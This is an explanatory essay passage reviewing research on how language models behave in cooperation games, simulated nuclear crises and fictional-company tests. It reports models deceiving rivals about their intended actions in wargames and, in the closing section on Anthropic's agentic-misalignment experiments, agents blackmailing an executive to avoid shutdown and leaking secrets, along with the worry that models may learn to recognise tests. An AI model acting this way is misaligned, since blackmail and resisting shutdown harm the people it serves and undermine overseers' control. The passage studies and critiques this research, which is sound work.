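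Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members.

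Players also had 20 tokens for a second stage. In the group with sanctions, a player could spend one token either to give another player one token or to destroy three of that player's tokens. Each player would end the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, and with 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Players giving 5 or less | Tokens earned per round |
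|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The top four are ordinary models and the rest are reasoning models. The researchers based their game on a human experiment in which people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and only Llama matched that. People also punished more than they rewarded, by about five to three, while every model rewarded more than it punished.

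The models' explanations also differed. Llama wrote that a large contribution would raise the group's earnings and might influence how others treated it. o1-mini, which chose the group without sanctions 72% of the time, wrote that it should contribute nothing because nobody there could punish it. The pattern largely held when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the payoffs and wording for these two models.

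The three rows for o3-mini, which show the model at three levels of reasoning effort, do not fit the paper's title neatly. Its average contribution rose with effort, but its earnings fell. At high effort, players averaged 37 tokens, less than if nobody had contributed. Rewards only move tokens between players, so punishment must have destroyed more than cooperation created. This result comes from a single run, but it is the closest either study comes to showing reasoning models harming each other.

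### Why a reasoning model is not simply a more intelligent one

o1 differs from GPT-4o in its training as well as its ability, so these results don't establish that intelligence makes machines selfish. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach reasoning models to solve problems, often ones with a correct answer. A prisoner's dilemma looks like an exercise from an economics textbook, and the textbook answer for a single round is to defect. The points are worth nothing to the model, so it may defect because it is treating the game as an exercise to solve.

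Li and Shirado suggest that training may explain both parts of their result. Human raters reward cooperative answers, which would make ordinary models generous by default. Reasoning methods, they argue, draw partly on programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The link to poker is speculative.

Comparisons within a single model are more informative, because the model's training stays the same and only the amount of reasoning changes. There are three of these in the two studies, and they disagree:

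- GPT-4o contributed to the public good in 96% of trials when it answered at once and in 33% when Li and Shirado made it work through 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut cooperation by a similar amount.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99% of trials without extended thinking and 93% with it.
- o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort rose.

In one of the GPT-4o trials, the list of steps ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest", which the rules of the game didn't require. GPT-4o wrote the list itself, so it seems to have treated thinking carefully about a game as thinking about how to win it. Reasoning from an assumption like that can lead to a selfish choice even when the assumption didn't come from the reasoning. This would explain why more reasoning changed GPT-4o so much and Claude so little.

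### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, gave the models many more ways to hurt others than the few available in the economic games. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns.

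Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions that Payne adapted from the work of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Payne numbered the rungs but showed the models only the descriptions.

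| Rungs | What they involve |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight kinds of concession, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic protest, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, deployments, a test explosion and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
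| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game outright. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had won outright by then, the one holding more territory won.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
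|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached 1000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that matched its announcement | 72% | 50% | 75% |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. Without a deadline it usually held back, and its rivals learned that they could attack it safely. With a deadline it reached 450 or higher in every game, and its median peak rose from 175, the forward deployment of nuclear weapons, to 900. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that certain defeat could overcome this reluctance, though he has no access to the details of its training. Even in its most extreme choices, GPT-5.2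 tried to limit strikes to military targets.

The same model, with the same abilities, therefore looked peaceful in some games and ruthless in others. The deadline may not fully explain the difference, because the games with deadlines also had different storylines, some about national survival.

#### Deception

Claude deceived its rivals selectively. Its actions below 200 on the ladder matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 were more aggressive than it had announced. On the last turn of one game against GPT-5.2, Claude announced that it would deploy nuclear weapons but instead threatened to destroy cities. Gemini departed from its announcements at every level, so its rivals could not predict when it would do what it had announced.

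This looks a lot like the patience a good planner needs, since a reputation for honesty in small things makes a later surprise more effective. But a model willing to escalate is not always willing to lie. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland. In one game, Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, reached the highest escalation score with few detected lies.

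#### What the 95% figure counts

News reports disagreed about whether the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games or only threatened to. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes threats in its headline but quotes Payne as saying that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that at least one tactical weapon was used in 20 of 21 matches. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives a figure of about 75%.

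Both 95% figures appear in Payne's paper, and each represents 20 of 21 games. The first counts games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. The second counts games in which at least one side reached 450 or higher, which Payne classes as tactical nuclear use. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling. Live Science's figure is close to 76%, the average of the three models' individual rates. That average is lower than 95% because often only one side in a game reached that level.

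Payne's 95% figure refers to nuclear use, but it defines use slightly too broadly. It covers every rung from 450 up, including the threats at 850 and 950. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon, so the number of games with an actual strike could be a little below 20. The count also includes accidents, which the simulation imposed on the players.

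All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, accidents raised GPT-5.2's choices of 950 and 725 to 1000, the level for all-out nuclear war.

#### No surrender

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Threats usually did not make opponents back down. After nuclear actions of any kind, including signals, the other side de-escalated 25% of the time. After actions at 450 or higher, it did so 14% to 18% of the time, depending on which of the paper's two counts one uses.

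In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that losing models "escalated or died trying", and he finds their lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming. It would be more alarming if the rules had given the models something to gain by conceding.

### Role-play, rules and prompts

Players in Payne's simulation won by gaining territory, which they did by choosing a higher rung on the escalation ladder than their rival. The victory conditions did not include deaths. Conceding while the rival attacked would only have brought defeat closer, so a model trying to win had no reason to do it. Refusing to concede in this game doesn't show how a model would act in a real war, just as never surrendering in the board game Risk doesn't show how a person would.

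The scenarios also pushed the models towards force. One included the sentence "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." Another included a statement that there are good reasons for the taboo on nuclear weapons, but that a nation facing annihilation must consider every option. The briefing for one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable, cunning and tolerant of risk, so Gemini was partly following that briefing when it praised its own unpredictability in the role.

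Payne replies that all three models played both leaders and still behaved very differently, so the script cannot fully explain their behaviour. This is a good defence of his findings about how the models differ, but a weaker one of his findings about the overall level of violence, because the rules rewarded escalation for every model and no humans played under the same rules for comparison.

A forum post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises how the simulation handles accidents. Once a player took a nuclear action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three rungs higher. The replacement was never milder. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games. The post also notes that no model chose actions at or above tactical strikes more than 11% of the time, so the results look much calmer when counted by turn than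 by game.

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, Leo Keay objects that abstract scenarios reveal little about how real crises escalate. He simulated specific conflicts, such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear strikes in these simulations were usually limited, and most conflicts ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. But Keay's instructions required the model to weigh escalation against restraint, which may have encouraged caution just as Payne's instructions encouraged force.

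These objections make it hard to infer that the models have a general wish to attack. They are less reassuring about models that advise governments or companies, because those models also work from a briefing someone else wrote. In the Greenland simulation, all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion. A model that readily adopts the aims in its instructions could do a lot of harm if a user gives it aggressive ones.

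### Larger and smaller models

Tests of ability cannot show whether stronger models are more aggressive. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, but they were following instructions to do so.

An early wargame study suggests that training affects how much models escalate. Stanford HAI (2024) reports that the most escalatory of five models was the only one not trained with human feedback. But because there was only one such model, other differences could explain the result.

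*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) allows a closer comparison because it includes larger and smaller models from the same companies. Each model advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest with a neighbour that had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike would win the game with no risk of retaliation. In one version, Alpha was losing and could win only by striking; in another, the two sides were level; in the third, Alpha was already certain to win. The table shows how often each model launched, out of 30 runs, when the prompt was in English.

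| Model | Strike needed to win | Sides level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (large) | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (medium) | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (large) | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (small) | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Launching did not rise or fall steadily with model size. The medium Claude model launched more than the smaller or larger one, and Gemini's larger model launched more than its smaller one in two versions but less in the third.

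The larger Claude and Gemini models responded more to whether a strike was needed, which hints at something closer to the strategic hypothesis. They attacked when it served a purpose and often held back when it did not. Between the first version and the last, the launch rate fell by 90 percentage points for Opus, 57 for Sonnet and only three for Haiku. It fell by 47 points for Gemini Pro and 14 for Gemini Flash. But GPT-5.2 was not selective at all, and the pattern does not hold in other languages. In Japanese, Sonnet was more selective than Opus, and in French, Gemini Pro launched every time. The models also differ in training as well as size.

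Language strongly affected how often some models launched. When the sides were level, Sonnet launched in 93% of English runs but only 17% of Japanese runs. Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in, using the version in which Alpha was already winning. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Without any instruction about language, it had launched in 40% of runs with the English prompt, so adding one sentence telling it to reason in English more than doubled the rate. Sonnet's Japanese reasoning often included moral concerns that were not in the prompt. The cause of the difference is unclear, but the model did not become less intelligent when it switched to Japanese.

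The setting matters even more than the language. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models chose a nuclear threat or strike between 8% and 23% of the time, and almost all of those choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose actual strikes most often, at 1.9%.

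Both studies tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike in all of Touchent's English-language runs but chose a strike in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Neither rate measures how aggressive the model is in general. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win, ruled out retaliation and did not mention civilians. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models had refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike.

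When Jensen and colleagues ran each escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. Seven of the eight models were most likely to choose a nuclear option when advising North Korea. They may have been predicting what North Korea would do rather than recommending the best option.

### Blackmail in fictional companies

In all these games, the instructions gave the model a rival to beat. Anthropic's 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment" came closer to testing whether a model would act against the people it works for. The researchers gave AI agents harmless business goals and access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the agent learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In others, the company's plans conflict with the agent's goal.

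*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes extracts from a report by Anthropic, in which models from every major developer tested showed at least some willingness to do harm. They blackmailed people, leaked secrets to competitors and, in extreme scenarios, took actions that could have led to a death. Anthropic attributes this to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion.

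This is much better evidence for instrumental convergence than the war games. Nobody had told the agents to protect themselves or to treat the executive as an enemy, and some worked out that blackmail would help. The blackmail also resembles proactive aggression, since the agents chose a victim and a method, although they were responding to a threat.

However, the scenarios were contrived. They gave the agent the means of blackmail and few other ways to reach its goal, so they show what models could do under pressure, not how often they would do it in real use. Anthropic knew of no such case outside testing at the time. A model might also have recognised the scenario as a story in which a secret affair was obviously going to matter, and followed the expected plot.

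*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage with four later models and found no harmful actions in 48 runs. Some of the blackmail runs reached their length limit before the model had finished, but in each of those the model was already refusing.

Twelve runs per model is a small sample, since a model that did harm 20% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of doing none in 12 runs. The scenarios had also been public for about a year, so developers could have trained their models to handle them, or the scenarios could have appeared in the training data. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public scenarios. A model that has learned to refuse blackmail in this scenario might refuse it in general, or it might only have learned to recognise the test.
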